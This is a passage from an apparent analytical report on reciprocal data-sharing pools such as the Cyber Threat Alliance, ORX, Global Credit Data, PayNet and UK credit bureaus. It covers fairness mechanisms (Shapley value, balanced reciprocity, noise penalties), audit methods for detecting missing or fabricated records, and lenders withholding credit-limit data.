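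Some members may be earning points for context that no recipient reads. Jenkins reported that members' automated systems often don't use the context they receive, and that gathering it can slow sharing down. He also warned that companies tend to set up automated sharing and then forget about it, although settings from three years earlier are probably no longer right.

The alliance also protects quality by accepting no anonymous submissions. Jenkins explained in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that every contribution carries the submitter's name, so members have to stand by what they share. A pool that promises anonymity, as ORX does, can't put that kind of peer pressure on its members.

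Some of the alliance's most useful exchanges earned no points under the formula Daniel had described, which gave none for reporting that a search had found nothing. When the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in 2017, security companies assumed that it was arriving by email and that somebody else must be seeing the emails. The alliance's members compared notes and found that none of them had seen one, so they could look elsewhere. Daniel estimated to SC Media that this shortened the response by 24 to 72 hours.

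Members also show one another research reports before publication, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead. Jenkins counted more than 215 reports and blog posts shared this way since May 2018, and he attributes this sharing to trust among people who meet regularly rather than to the scoring. The points seem to work best for the routine flow of 3.5 million indicators a month.

Specialists are hard to score fairly in any points system. A company that protects only industrial control systems may see few attacks, but those few could matter a great deal to some recipients. Daniel said the alliance was still learning how to handle such members. It had never expelled anyone for freeloading, which could mean that the rule works or that the minimum is easy to meet.

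Others in the field doubt that volume is worth rewarding. Virus Bulletin's *Stop the flood*, the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, warns that too much emphasis on quantity without quality control can weaken defences. It adds that the same item can be valuable in one region and nearly useless in another. If so, no single score would be right for every recipient.

### When the return depends on rivals

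STR, a hotel benchmarking business owned by the property data company CoStar, runs a programme called Forward STAR that shows hotels how bookings are building up. Under CoStar's *Forward STAR Data Reporting Guidelines*, a hotel that wants weekly reports must state how many rooms it has available and how many are booked for each of the next 90 days. For monthly reports, it must give the same figures for each of the next 365 days.

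In return, STR reports the share of rooms already booked, and how bookings are changing, for the hotel and its local market. A hotel that pays for the extra subscription also gets the figures for its competitive set, a group of hotels it regards as direct rivals. A hotel with 120 of its 200 rooms reserved for a Friday in June is 60% booked. If its competitive set is 80% booked for that night, the hotel may be charging too much.

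This is close to level matching, except that each hotel submits its own daily figures and sees its rivals' figures only in combined form. CoStar's *Competitive Set Guidelines* require at least four participating hotels besides the one receiving the report. If a set breaks the rules, CoStar may suppress its figures or delete the set.

A hotel can therefore report faithfully and still get no comparison with its rivals, because too few of them take part. STR (2020) reserves the right, in its agreement with participants, to decide whether enough hotels have reported. If a rival stops reporting for three months in a row, STR allows its removal from the comparison set, but only if the remaining hotels still satisfy the rules. A hotel with three real competitors would have to add a fourth from further away and accept a poorer comparison.

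None of the five schemes appears to scale a member's access in proportion to how much it gives.

| Scheme | Unit | Scope | Access earned | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK credit bureaus | Credit account | Every account in a portfolio, or every default | The same level of data, for permitted decisions | Lenders content with default data can keep their good accounts back |
| Global Credit Data (loss data) | One bank's experience of a borrower's default | Resolved defaults, or resolved and unresolved | The same kinds of case | Only banks that want others' unresolved cases have a reason to report their own |
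| ORX (2012 rules) | Loss event of €20,000 or more | All banking activities and countries, with full history and matching gross income | Pooled loss events, with no quota | Slow, and leaves out small losses and near misses |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | Observable and its context | Whatever the member chooses to share, up to a minimum score | All shared data | The known scoring rewards volume and context, not importance |
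| STR's Forward STAR | A hotel's available and booked rooms for each night | The next 90 or 365 days | Combined figures for the market and, by subscription, for chosen rivals | No comparison with rivals if too few report |

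## Formulas that scale access to contribution

A pool could also let a member's access rise with every record it gives. Cook, Bonin and Rodriguez (2022) patented such a design for Early Warning Services, a US company, in *System and Method of Reciprocal Data Sharing*. They object to exchanges in which contributing a single record gives a member access to the whole database. In one of their examples, a large firm has 20 million customers and hundreds of small firms have a few thousand each. The large firm may stay out because its competitors could use the whole database after contributing far fewer records.

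### A limit on each member's searches

In the simplest version, a member may read twice as many records as it has contributed, so contributing 10,000 lets it read 20,000. Members can also set their own rates for firms that request their data, depending on whether the firm is a competitor and how it plans to use the data. The exchange multiplies the requesting firm's contribution by both rates, then subtracts the records it has already read from that member to find how many more it may read.

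In the patent's worked example, firm A has contributed 100,000 records and has read 53,000 of firm B's. B, a competitor of A, has set multipliers of 0.5 for competitors, 1 for advertising and 4 for fraud prevention. If A requests B's data for advertising, the result is 100,000 × 0.5 × 1 − 53,000 = −3,000, and the exchange refuses. For fraud prevention, the result is 100,000 × 0.5 × 4 − 53,000 = 147,000, and the exchange supplies the data. B can therefore help A catch fraudsters without helping A win customers, provided that A is honest about its purpose.

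A's 100,000 records may count in full with every other member, so the limit can be looser than it looks. If 50 firms in other industries each set a combined rate of 3, A could read 300,000 records from each, or 15 million in total. The patent also allows a single cap on the total.

Another version assigns points to each field in a record. A name is worth 10 points, an email address or credit score 8, a postal address 5, and a full record 35. The operator can set these values without regard to a field's contents, in which case a wrong address would earn as much as a correct one.

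The patent doesn't show that any exchange has used these limits. They would work poorly for a credit bureau, because a lender that had used up its allowance would have to judge its next applicant without the data. Both versions also give full credit for records the pool already has.

### Crediting firms whose data overlap

The Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, accounts for overlap between firms' contributions. It credits each firm with the value it adds to the group already formed when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

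Suppose three firms keep lists of accounts that fraudsters use. A and B each list 100 accounts, 80 of which are on both lists. C lists 60 that neither A nor B has. If the value of a pool is the number of different accounts in it, the three lists together are worth 180.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 100 | 60 |
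| B, C, A | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All three firms get the same credit. If the pool counted records instead, C would get 23%, because it supplied 60 of the 260 records.

Three firms can join in six orders, but ten can join in more than 3.6 million, so an operator may average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Agreeing on what a combination of data is worth is harder. A simple count works for the fraud lists only if every account matters equally. Banks that pool loss records want better estimates, but the same records may improve one bank's estimates a lot and another's hardly at all.

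### Why copyable data need different rules

The Shapley value is a way of dividing something scarce. If the three firms had earned €180 together, each would get €60. But if each firm got 60 of the pool's 180 accounts, A and B would each end up with fewer than the 100 they started with. Since data can be copied, all three firms could have all 180.

One way to adapt the formula is to give full access to the firm with the largest Shapley value and scale the others' access to match. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) argues that this can still be unfair between two members. It proposes a condition called balanced reciprocity, which requires any two members to gain equally from each other's presence. Otherwise, the member that gains less can threaten to leave and demand concessions.

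In their example, three firms hold data worth 1, 2 and 3, with no overlap, so the full pool is worth 6.

| Firm's own data | Reward under the scaled Shapley value | Reward under balanced reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

Under the scaled Shapley value, the smallest firm would lose 0.5 if the largest left, while the largest would lose 1 if the smallest left. Under balanced reciprocity, each would lose 1 if the other left.

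Filter and colleagues prove that at most one set of rewards satisfies balanced reciprocity if at least one member of any pool gets the pool's full value and outsiders get only the value of their own data. Such a set always exists if adding a member never makes a pool less valuable. For the fraud lists, it gives all three firms all 180 accounts. A and B would each lose 20 accounts if the other left, while A and C would each lose 60, as would B and C.

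A pool that adopted the rule might have trouble admitting new members. In a four-firm example from the same paper, one firm's reward falls from 7 to 5 when the fourth firm joins, because the others then need its data less. That firm would have good reason to vote against the newcomer. The operator would also have to value every possible combination of members, and 30 firms can form more than a billion combinations.

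### Swapping record for record

If no records overlap and all are worth the same, balanced reciprocity is a simple swap in which each firm in a pair gives the other as many records as the firm with fewer has. In the last table, the firm with 1 record gets 1 from each of the others and ends up with 3, counting its own. The firm with 2 gets 1 from the firm with the fewest and 2 from the firm with the most, and ends up with 5.

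*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) studies this swap when firms also choose how much data to collect. Each record costs a firm a fixed amount, and extra records bring diminishing benefits. If firm i collects xᵢ records, it keeps those and gets the smaller of xᵢ and xⱼ records from each other firm j.

Suppose three identical firms each pay 1 per record they collect, and the next record is worth 30 divided by the number a firm already has. A firm on its own would stop at 30 records. If the three shared everything unconditionally, they would stop at 30 in total, because another record would cost the firm collecting it more than it was worth to that firm.

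Under the swap rule, all three firms can collect 30 records each and end up with 90. A firm that collected one fewer would save 1 but lose three records, its own and one from each partner, worth about a third each. A firm that collected one more would spend 1 on a record worth a third, because the others would have nothing more to swap for it.

The rule doesn't guarantee this outcome. In this example, any common level from 10 to 30 is stable, since no firm gains by changing its level alone. As with the simple give-to-get rule, firms can get stuck at a low level of contribution. The operator can help by asking the firms about their costs and needs, calculating the highest stable levels and recommending them.

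Hakim and colleagues prove that no other outcome would make some firm better off without making another worse off. They also prove that firms have no reason to lie about their costs and needs, as long as the other firms are honest and the operator can enforce its recommendations. The operator can enforce them by cutting off any firm that submits less than recommended and giving no extra credit for more.

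Without enforcement, a firm can gain more by lying. Suppose firm 1 gains 100 if it gets at least 10 records, firm 2 gains 20 if it gets at least 8, and each record costs 1 to collect. If both tell the truth, the operator recommends that firm 1 collect 6 and firm 2 collect 4. After the swap, firm 1 has its 10 records and a net gain of 94. If firm 1 instead claims to have no use for data, the operator tells firm 2 to collect 8. Firm 1 then secretly collects 5 and swaps them for 5 of firm 2's, for a net gain of 95.

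The model values data by counting records, so the records must be interchangeable, distinct and genuine. With the fraud lists, a record-for-record swap would limit C to 60 of A's 100 accounts, while balanced reciprocity would give it all 100. A firm might also declare only some of its data and privately combine the rest with what it receives. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proves that one sharing contract removes the gain from such misreporting if each addition of data improves precision less than the one before.

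The model fits a hospital deciding how many patients to enrol in a study better than it fits a loss-data consortium, because banks don't choose how many losses they have.

### Exchanges that no group would leave

*On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) measures data by its usefulness to each recipient. It assumes that firms already have their data and can share any fraction of it with each of the others. It also assumes a trusted server with access to all the data and each firm's prediction task, which can therefore calculate how much any bundle of data would help. A rule such as the Shapley value then divides credit for each firm's benefit among the firms that supplied the data.

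The exchange has to be both reciprocal and core-stable. Reciprocity means that the benefit each firm receives matches the credit it earns from helping others. Core stability means that no group of firms could all do better by swapping data only among themselves. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since an exchange where nobody shares anything is reciprocal and one where everybody shares everything is stable.

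Suppose all of A's data would be worth 10 to B, and all of B's would be worth 4 to A. If usefulness rises in proportion to the amount shared, B gives everything and A gives 40%. Each then receives 4 and earns credit for 4. No other swap would be better for both, because A already has everything B can offer. But B goes without data worth 6 to it, which A could have copied for B without losing anything.

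The main theorem is that an exchange meeting both conditions always exists if extra data never hurts and its usefulness changes without sudden jumps. The credit rule must give nothing to a firm that shares nothing, never cut a firm's credit for sharing more, and divide the whole benefit among the firms.

The proof depends on finding exchanges in which the firms can be ranked. The first firm gets everyone's data, so no breakaway group can offer it more. The second gets all the data except perhaps some of the first firm's, so it could do better only in a group that included the first, which has nothing to gain by leaving. The same argument applies to each firm down the ranking, so no firm leaves.

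The theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find the exchange. *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* (Akrami and Chaudhury, 2026) gives an efficient method for approximate reciprocity when the firms' data overlap. The method starts with every firm sharing everything and only reduces what firms share. The paper also proves that the problem is computationally hard when datasets are worth more together than apart, as they could be if one firm knew customers' incomes and another knew their repayment histories. This holds even if each firm's credit is easy to calculate.

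These results leave out competition between the members. Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, add it by letting each firm's market share depend on how its predictions compare with its rivals'. If all customers go to the most accurate firm, a stable exchange always exists. If customers respond more gradually, a stable exchange may not exist, because even a small improvement wins some business. A firm may then agree to give much more data than it gets, and break up the existing exchange.

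Tang and colleagues show that stability returns if the firms in a group split their revenue equally, but competitors would have obvious legal trouble doing that. The patent's lower rate for competitors is a much milder response to the same problem, though it doesn't guarantee stability.

A real operator would also struggle to act as the trusted server. Credit bureaus and loss-data consortia already hold their members' records, but they would need to know how each member uses the data and how much it values better predictions. Members may guard that information more closely than their records.

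### Adding noise to deter fabrication

A formula that rewards volume gives firms a reason to invent data. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, describe how a firm could meet a minimum contribution with fake records, collect everyone else's data, and leave its own fakes out of its analysis. Simple quality checks may not catch the fakes, because the firm can gather a few real records and generate many more that resemble them.

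Their solution is for firms that all want to estimate the same average, such as the average loss on a particular type of loan. The operator compares each firm's submission with a random sample of the other firms' records. It gives the firm that sample unchanged, but adds random noise to the rest of the others' records before handing them over. The amount of noise depends on how far apart the two averages are:

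noise variance = α² × (firm's average − sample's average)²

The operator calculates α from the number of firms, the cost of a record and the natural spread of the data. It also tells the firm how much noise it added, so the firm can give the noisy records less weight.

Suppose there are 25 firms, the records have a standard deviation of 10, and each record costs 0.01 in the same units as squared error. A firm on its own would collect 100 records. In the pool, the recommended number per firm is 10 ÷ √(0.01 × 25) = 20. The other 24 firms supply 480 records, and the operator returns 20 of them clean and 460 with noise. The published equation for α gives an α² of about 28.

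The table shows the gaps and penalties for three firms. The first two gaps are typical for the submissions described, and the third is an invented example of a bad guess. A firm's penalty is its expected squared error plus what it spent on collecting data, so lower is better.

| What the firm submits | Gap between averages | Noise variance | Clean records that the 460 noisy ones are worth | Penalty |
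|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real records | 2 | 112 | 217 | 0.6 |
| 2 real records and 18 generated from them | 5 | 700 | 58 | 1.3 |
| 20 invented records | 20 | 11,200 | 4 | 4.2 |

A firm working alone would have a penalty of 2, so the third firm would have done better to stay out and collect its own data. The second firm still does better than it would alone, but worse than if it had collected all 20 records. In a pool with a minimum of 20 records and no noise, a firm that faked all of them would have a penalty of 0.2, half an honest member's penalty.

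Chen and colleagues prove that no firm gains by collecting less data or altering it if the others follow the recommended strategy. Every firm also does better than it would alone. The noise harms honest firms too, since two unaltered samples rarely have the same average, but the firms' combined penalty is at most twice the lowest possible.

The proof requires all records to come from one normal distribution with a known variance. An approximate version covers other distributions with limited variance. With four firms or fewer, the operator returns everything without adding noise.

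A firm could also fake data with the right average but the wrong spread. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution instead. In the basic version, the operator picks one value at random from the other firms' data, say a loss of €50,000. The operator then uses the firm's submission to predict what share of the others' remaining losses is smaller than that, and penalises the firm by the square of the error. If the true share is 35%, the penalty is 0.0025 for a submission that implies 30% and 0.1225 for one that implies 70%.

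This method doesn't need normally distributed data. For text and images, the operator compares numerical features of the items. Clinton and colleagues tested it on submissions padded with output from language models and image generators, and these received larger penalties than honest submissions.

However, synthetic data don't always make a dataset worse. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) proposes a way to reward both honesty and the value of a contribution, and it counts helpful synthetic data as truthful. The paper acknowledges that it has no ground truth for judging synthetic data.

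All these checks depend on other firms' data. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that when nobody else contributes, a firm can submit fabricated data without losing any payment.

Noise would also make a credit bureau useless, because a lender needs an applicant's actual debts. Noise could work better in a loss-data consortium, where banks want averages and have many comparable defaults, but only if the banks lend to similar borrowers. A bank that specialised in shipping loans could report every loss accurately and still get noisier data than the rest because its losses were different. The first firm to see a new kind of loss would have the same problem, even though its records might be the ones the others most needed.

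## Auditing what members contribute

The alternative to penalising unusual data is to audit submissions by checking them against other evidence and asking members about anything that looks wrong. An auditor needs to know whether each record is accurate, whether any are missing, and whether the member classifies records the way other members do.

Suppose a bank submits records of 500 defaulted loans. It may have entered the wrong recovery amount for one loan, or left out 30 loans from a subsidiary whose computer system it never connected. Or it may count a loan as defaulted after six months of missed payments when other members do so after three. In that case, every record could be accurate and the set complete by the bank's own definition, but the figures would still mislead. They would exclude borrowers who fell four months behind and then caught up, so the bank would seem to have fewer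 defaults and larger average losses per default than other members.

Missing records are the hardest of these problems to find. To test accuracy, an auditor picks a record from the submission and compares it with the loan file. To test completeness, the auditor picks a loan from the bank's books and looks for it in the submission, which a pool operator can't do if it never sees the books. If a bank submits 500 of its 530 loans, the operator can't tell from those 500 records that 30 are missing.

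A bank that wants to hide a loan may also leave it off the list it shows the auditor. The most useful lists are therefore ones that someone else keeps or that the bank needs for another purpose.

### PayNet: reading the lender's own systems

Liberti and colleagues describe how PayNet, the US equipment finance bureau, pulled records directly from its members' systems. A lender presumably used the same systems to bill customers and chase late payments, so false entries would have disrupted its own business. PayNet tested the data at the start and kept auditing them for completeness and accuracy.

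PayNet also compared each lender's data with other evidence. The lender's earlier data could show that a contract with two years left to run had disappeared since the last collection. Trade and macroeconomic data could show that late payments to the lender had fallen while those to everyone else rose. Other lenders' files could show that a haulier who seemed to be paying one lender on time was three months behind with the rest. None of these discrepancies would prove misreporting, but each would give PayNet a reason to question the lender.

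PayNet could use public filings to look for missing contracts. A US lender that finances a truck files a notice with the state to establish its right to the truck if the borrower defaults. States keep searchable online records of these notices that go back to the 1990s or earlier. PayNet could take a notice that named a lender and look for the matching contract in that lender's data. A lender could escape this check by not filing, but it would then risk losing the truck to another creditor.

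The notices contain no payment information and usually omit the terms of the contract. PayNet could use them to detect a missing contract, but not to detect that a lender had reported a late payer as punctual. Detecting a false payment report required data from the borrower's other lenders, and before the bureau opened, about a fifth of borrowers dealt with only one of the lenders in the study.

Members that misreported to PayNet faced exclusion and possible lawsuits from borrowers and other members. Exclusion was a serious threat because members had to buy reports on individual borrowers and couldn't download files in bulk, so a lender that lost its membership couldn't keep a copy of the pool.

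Liberti and colleagues conclude that these arrangements help ensure complete sharing and prevent the kind of manipulation that two of them had documented earlier in a compulsory system. Their conclusion rests on the design of PayNet's checks rather than on a count of the errors they caught. Their study also depends on lenders having handed over all their old contracts. PayNet could start from both the lender's own systems and a public list, which few pools can do.

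### ORX: questioning a loss without naming the bank

Operational losses leave fewer public records than truck loans. A court may publish a large settlement, but nobody outside a bank records that a clerk paid the same invoice twice. ORX therefore has to rely mostly on the data banks send and on the banks' answers to its questions.

The 2012 rulebook by Laycock lists four processes: tests when a member delivers its data, further tests during the quarterly cycle, a periodic review of the member's portfolio, and an annual attestation. In each cycle, ORX's secretariat ran predefined tests and shared the results with the accounting firm PwC. PwC contacted the banks that had reported the losses in question and relayed their answers to ORX and its quality assurance working group. The group then decided whether the data were good enough to publish.

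Suppose a test flagged a €40 million loss that a bank had filed under retail banking, although only investment banks sell the product involved. PwC could ask the bank about it and pass the explanation to the working group without naming the bank. Relaying queries through PwC seems meant to protect the anonymity that ORX promises its members. It also adds a step to every query, and a slow reply can delay publication for everyone.

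ORX therefore included a member's responsiveness to PwC among the five aspects of data quality it assessed each quarter. The others were timeliness, format, completeness and adherence to the reporting standards. The rules also required accuracy, but it wasn't among the five. From outside a bank, ORX could see that a date was in the wrong format, but not that the bank had entered a €3 million loss as €2 million.

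ORX expected each member bank to check its own data for such errors in a yearly review of data quality. The review had to involve someone independent of the people who compiled the data, such as the bank's own credit department or another team with experience of classifying data. A review that the bank had already done for its regulator also counted.

ORX did more about comparability. Banks could keep their own definitions internally but had to translate their losses into ORX's categories before submitting them. If a borrower gets a loan with forged documents and never repays it, one bank may book a credit loss and another an operational loss from fraud. Both entries are accurate, but a pool that contained only one of them would give a false comparison between the banks. The rulebook had a section on the boundary between credit and operational losses, and a second working group issued clarifications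 when members or the quality assurance group raised a question. The ORX standards of September 2025 add a common list of event types and causes.

**Members' totals give only a rough check for missing losses.** ORX can compare the number of losses each bank reports with its gross income. At the invented rate used earlier, 10 events per billion euros of income, a bank with €10 billion should report about 100 events a year. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would bring the number to 90 or below in about one year in six. ORX would therefore struggle to tell a bank that hid 10 losses from one that had a good year, though it would notice if a bank hid 40. Real banks also differ for reasons other than chance, so even a large gap may have an innocent explanation.

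Rare events are much harder to check this way. A bank that should expect one event of a certain kind every two years will honestly report none in about 61% of years, so the operator learns very little from a zero.

The ORX banking database averages about 16,000 events for each of the 79 banks in its latest summary. ORX Cyber, a separate "give to get" exchange for cyber risk events, is much smaller, with more than 500 events from more than 35 subscribers, or roughly 14 each (ORX, 2026). ORX checks these records for consistency and comparability too, but with so few per firm, comparing totals could not show that a firm had left out an event.

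### Global Credit Data: auditing from outside the bank

Global Credit Data doesn't audit the data systems at its member banks, because "that would be too intrusive". It relies on each bank's internal audit and validation, and examines the data each bank sends.

A bank submitting data to Global Credit Data uploads its file to a portal, which automatically tests the fields and values. The bank can run as many trial submissions as it likes before making a firm one. Trials help banks correct mistakes, but they could also show a dishonest bank what will pass the tests. Global Credit Data's staff then check the firm submission by hand for biases and bad data before combining it with other banks' data.

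Staff may question data that passed every automated test. For example, if a bank reports far higher recoveries on shipping loans than other banks do, staff can ask it to reconsider those figures. Once a year, outside the normal cycle, they also audit each member's full data set for completeness and compatibility with other banks' data. Each bank gets a quality score that compares it with other members, along with reports comparing its key statistics with theirs.

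Global Credit Data never changes or removes a value itself. It advises the bank to make the correction, and says members usually do so quickly. This leaves the bank responsible for its own records and means the data in the pool should match the bank's own.

That match is also the main safeguard against made-up data. When a bank gets data back from the pool, a field marks the records the bank supplied, so its auditors and regulators can compare them with its books. Global Credit Data accepts that a member could supply false data, but argues that this would take collusive fraud and that anyone who checked the returned records would see they were fake.

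The argument is persuasive for invented loans but weaker for missing ones, because one employee could leave out a group of loans by setting a filter wrongly, without any collusion. An auditor who started from the records the bank submitted would confirm that they were all genuine but would miss the omitted loans. Finding those would require starting from the bank's full list of defaults. Such a list should exist, since banks have to use their own default history to build loss models, but only someone with access to the bank can use it.

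Global Credit Data avoids some problems in comparing banks' default rates by calculating the rates itself. Banks supply anonymised data on every borrower in the portfolio, and Global Credit Data applies one method to all of it. If a bank starts the year with 1,000 borrowers, of whom 10 default and 200 repay and leave, its default rate is 1% if everyone is counted and 1.25% if those who left are excluded. Neither method is wrong, but rates calculated by different methods are not comparable.

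Banks still use their own judgement when they translate their internal credit grades into those of the rating agency S&P, and a generous translation would make their borrowers look safer than they are. Comparing default rates across members can help detect this. If one bank's borrowers in a given grade default three times as often as everyone else's, the bank has probably graded them too generously.

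### The UK: certification and complaints

British bureaus receive lenders' files every month and check the quality of the data. The guide for lenders in Fair4All Finance's *RM08 Credit Reference Agency* (2024) covers these checks, the correction of errors, and events such as a pandemic, when lenders may have to override their standard reporting for large numbers of customers. Without the override, a customer who skips a payment with the lender's permission would appear to be in arrears. If only some lenders make the override, customers in the same position will have different credit files.

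The British system depends heavily on lenders checking themselves. The seventh of the *Information Sharing Principles of Reciprocity* makes each lender responsible for monitoring and certifying its own compliance, and the quality, completeness and accuracy of its data. The document suggests that lenders make this part of their internal audits. Bureaus' contracts should also refer to a right to audit lenders' data processes.

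A lender nominates a senior person as its compliance officer within 28 days of adopting the principles. The steering committee, acting through the bureaus, asks the chief executive or another senior officer "from time to time" to confirm that the lender complies. This signed statement, or attestation, makes a named person answerable for the lender's records but doesn't itself test them. Being answerable may prompt that person to order a proper check before signing.

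A lender that reports only defaults may have nothing to report for months after launching a new mortgage. The committee treats this as a nil return. The lender complies if it has supplied acceptable test files and is able to send data each month. The test files show that the lender could report a default, but they don't show whether it has had any.

If somebody suspects a breach, the complaint goes through these steps:

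1. The complainant sends full details to the committee's secretary, for the attention of the chair.
2. The chair passes them to the lender's compliance officer or chief executive, who has 28 days to reply in writing.
3. If the matter remains unresolved, a full meeting of the committee considers the replies and the evidence.
4. If the committee still sees a breach, the chair writes to the chief executive with its reasons and allows 14 days for a response.
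5. Mediation begins, with the bureaus concerned taking part.
6. If all efforts at mediation fail, the committee asks the bureau to enforce its contract with the lender.

The fixed periods add up to six weeks, but the process can take longer because mediation has no deadline and the committee has to meet only twice a year unless a member calls an emergency meeting. The lender keeps its access to the data until at least the last step.

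The process also begins only when somebody notices a problem. A lender may notice that a rival is targeting its customers, which the principles forbid, but it can't tell when a record is missing. Borrowers can tell, because they know what they owe and can check their own credit files. Those with good records may complain about a missing loan, but those who have defaulted have little reason to.

Doubts about governance go back to at least 2006, when the committee told lenders in the letter *Credit Data Sharing Governance* that a parliamentary committee's close interest had prompted it to reconsider the arrangements. The Credit Information Market Interim Working Group's *Response to the FCA Credit Information Market Study* (2025) set out a stricter system for the committee's successor.

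Under this design, each lender signs a contract with the new body and appears on a public register, which bureaus check before supplying data. The lender names a responsible employee, attests to its compliance every year and assesses itself frequently. It can report its own breaches or those of other members. The new body can also audit a lender, a right that until now has belonged to the bureaus.

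A bureau would handle a lender's first breach privately, by agreeing a plan with the lender to fix it. The new body would learn of the breach only if the lender reported it or the attestation revealed it. If the lender didn't carry out the plan, the case would go to the new body's board, then to the relevant regulator, and finally, if still in dispute, to an independent arbitrator whose decision would bind both sides. The working group preferred arbitration to the courts because it wanted to keep breaches private.

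The body could suspend a lender's access, but the working group expected this to happen "infrequently and only in truly exceptional circumstances". Suspension calls for caution because lenders rely on bureau data to decide whom to lend to, and because it could hurt the rest of the pool. Under the existing principles, a bureau must remove a lender's live accounts from its files once the lender stops sharing. If a large bank responded to suspension by withdrawing its data, the bureau would lose a customer and every other lender would know less.

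The working group recommended that the new body act only on reported problems in its first year or two. That would save money while the body is small, but it would leave the reporting of missing records largely to the lenders that omitted them. The FCA (2026) expected the body to be fully operational by summer 2026. The body described itself as "self-regulatory" when it joined UKRN, a network of British regulators.

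### The chance of catching an omission

How likely is an operator to find records that a member has hidden? Suppose each hidden record has a probability s of turning up in another source that the operator checks, such as a public filing. The record escapes with probability 1 − s. If a member hides k records, and each one's chance is independent of the others', all of them escape with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The operator therefore finds at least one with probability

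1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Chance of seeing each record (s) | Hide 1 record | Hide 10 records | Hide 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | Almost 100% |

Even a weak check will probably expose a lender that hides many contracts. If each hidden contract has a 5% chance of being detected, a lender that hides one will escape notice 95% of the time, but a lender that hides 100 will escape less than 1% of the time.

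The operator can raise s by checking more often, but only up to a point. Suppose 40% of contracts appear in public filings, and the operator compares a random eighth of the filings with members' data each quarter. The chance of finding a given hidden contract in a quarter is 40% × 1/8, or 5%. The cumulative chance rises to about 26% after eight quarters and about 37% after 20. It can never exceed 40%, because the other 60% of contracts don't appear in public filings.

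The formula assumes that the operator detects each hidden record independently of the others, which is often wrong. If a bank forgets to connect a subsidiary's computer system, and the subsidiary's loans appear in no outside source, the operator is as likely to miss all 100 loans as to miss one. A member can also avoid detection deliberately by hiding only records that no outside source contains. In the extreme case, where outside sources show either all the hidden records or none of them, the chance of detection stays at 5% however many the member hides.

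An operator also has to tell hidden records from harmless mismatches. A public filing may misspell the borrower's name or remain on record after the borrower has paid off the loan. If 2% of a lender's 10,000 contracts produce mismatches for these reasons, the operator has 200 to investigate. One hidden contract with a filing would raise that number to 201, and a hundred would raise it to 300, which is much easier to notice.

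Whether a check deters members also depends on the penalty. If hiding one record gains a lender 1, and s is 5%, the threat of exclusion deters the lender only if access is worth more than 20 to it. For an ordinary loan record, access to the whole pool is worth far more than 20 times the gain from hiding one such record. But if the operator excludes only one in ten of the members it catches, access has to be worth more than 200 for the threat to work. And if a record is so damaging that hiding it is worth a tenth of the value of membership, a 5% chance of exclusion isn't enough, even if the operator excludes every member it catches.

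Checks also differ in how much they intrude on the member. In the table, "low" means the operator works with data it already has or can get elsewhere, and "high" means it needs access to the member's own systems or books.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of format and values (ORX, Global Credit Data) | Blank fields, impossible dates, invalid codes | Plausible errors and missing records | Low |
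| Comparison with the member's earlier data (PayNet) | Records that vanish or change without explanation | Records the member never supplied | Low |
| Comparison with other members' figures (Global Credit Data) | Unusual loss rates, different classifications, large gaps | Small omissions and missing rare events | Low |
| Other lenders' records of the same borrower (PayNet) | Conflicting accounts of how the borrower pays | Borrowers with only one lender | Low |
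| Public filings (PayNet) | Missing contracts | Contracts without a filing, and false payment histories | Low |
| Queries through an outside firm (ORX) | Errors behind records that look odd | Anything that no test picks out | Moderate |
| Attestation by a senior officer (UK, and proposed for its successor body) | Problems the officer finds before signing | Problems the officer doesn't know about or conceals | Moderate |
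| Complaints from other members (UK) | Visible misuse of shared data | Records that no other member knows exist | Low until a complaint arrives |
| Direct extraction from the member's systems (PayNet) | Differences between what the member uses and what it shares | Business that the member records elsewhere | High |
| Audit that starts from the member's books | Inaccurate, missing and misclassified records | Records that the member keeps off its books | High |

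## How members game the rule and how pools respond

A lender can report every account and still withhold the most valuable part of each record by leaving one field blank. US credit card issuers have done this twice, first with credit limits and later with the amounts customers paid.

The US consumer credit bureaus have no give-to-get rule, so neither case broke one. American lenders share data voluntarily and can buy it without supplying any (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025, *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*). But members of a stricter pool would have the same motives, and what the issuers did would have satisfied a rule that only required each account to be present.

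### Leaving out credit limits

US credit scores depend partly on utilisation, a cardholder's balance divided by the credit limit. If an issuer doesn't report the limit, the bureau substitutes the highest balance ever recorded on the card. Suppose a customer owes $1,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit and has never owed more than $1,250. The true utilisation is 20%, but the bureau calculates 80%. The customer looks short of money to other lenders, so they are less likely to make a good offer. The issuer can still tell that the customer is safe because it knows the real limit.

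In 1999, about a third of the revolving accounts (mostly credit and store cards) in one national bureau's files were missing a credit limit. The share was 40% among banks' accounts, and 70% of consumers had at least one account with a missing limit. More than half of the bank accounts without a limit had apparent utilisation above 75%, compared with fewer than a fifth of those with a limit. By June 2003, the share of revolving accounts without a limit had fallen to 14%, but 46% of consumers were still affected.

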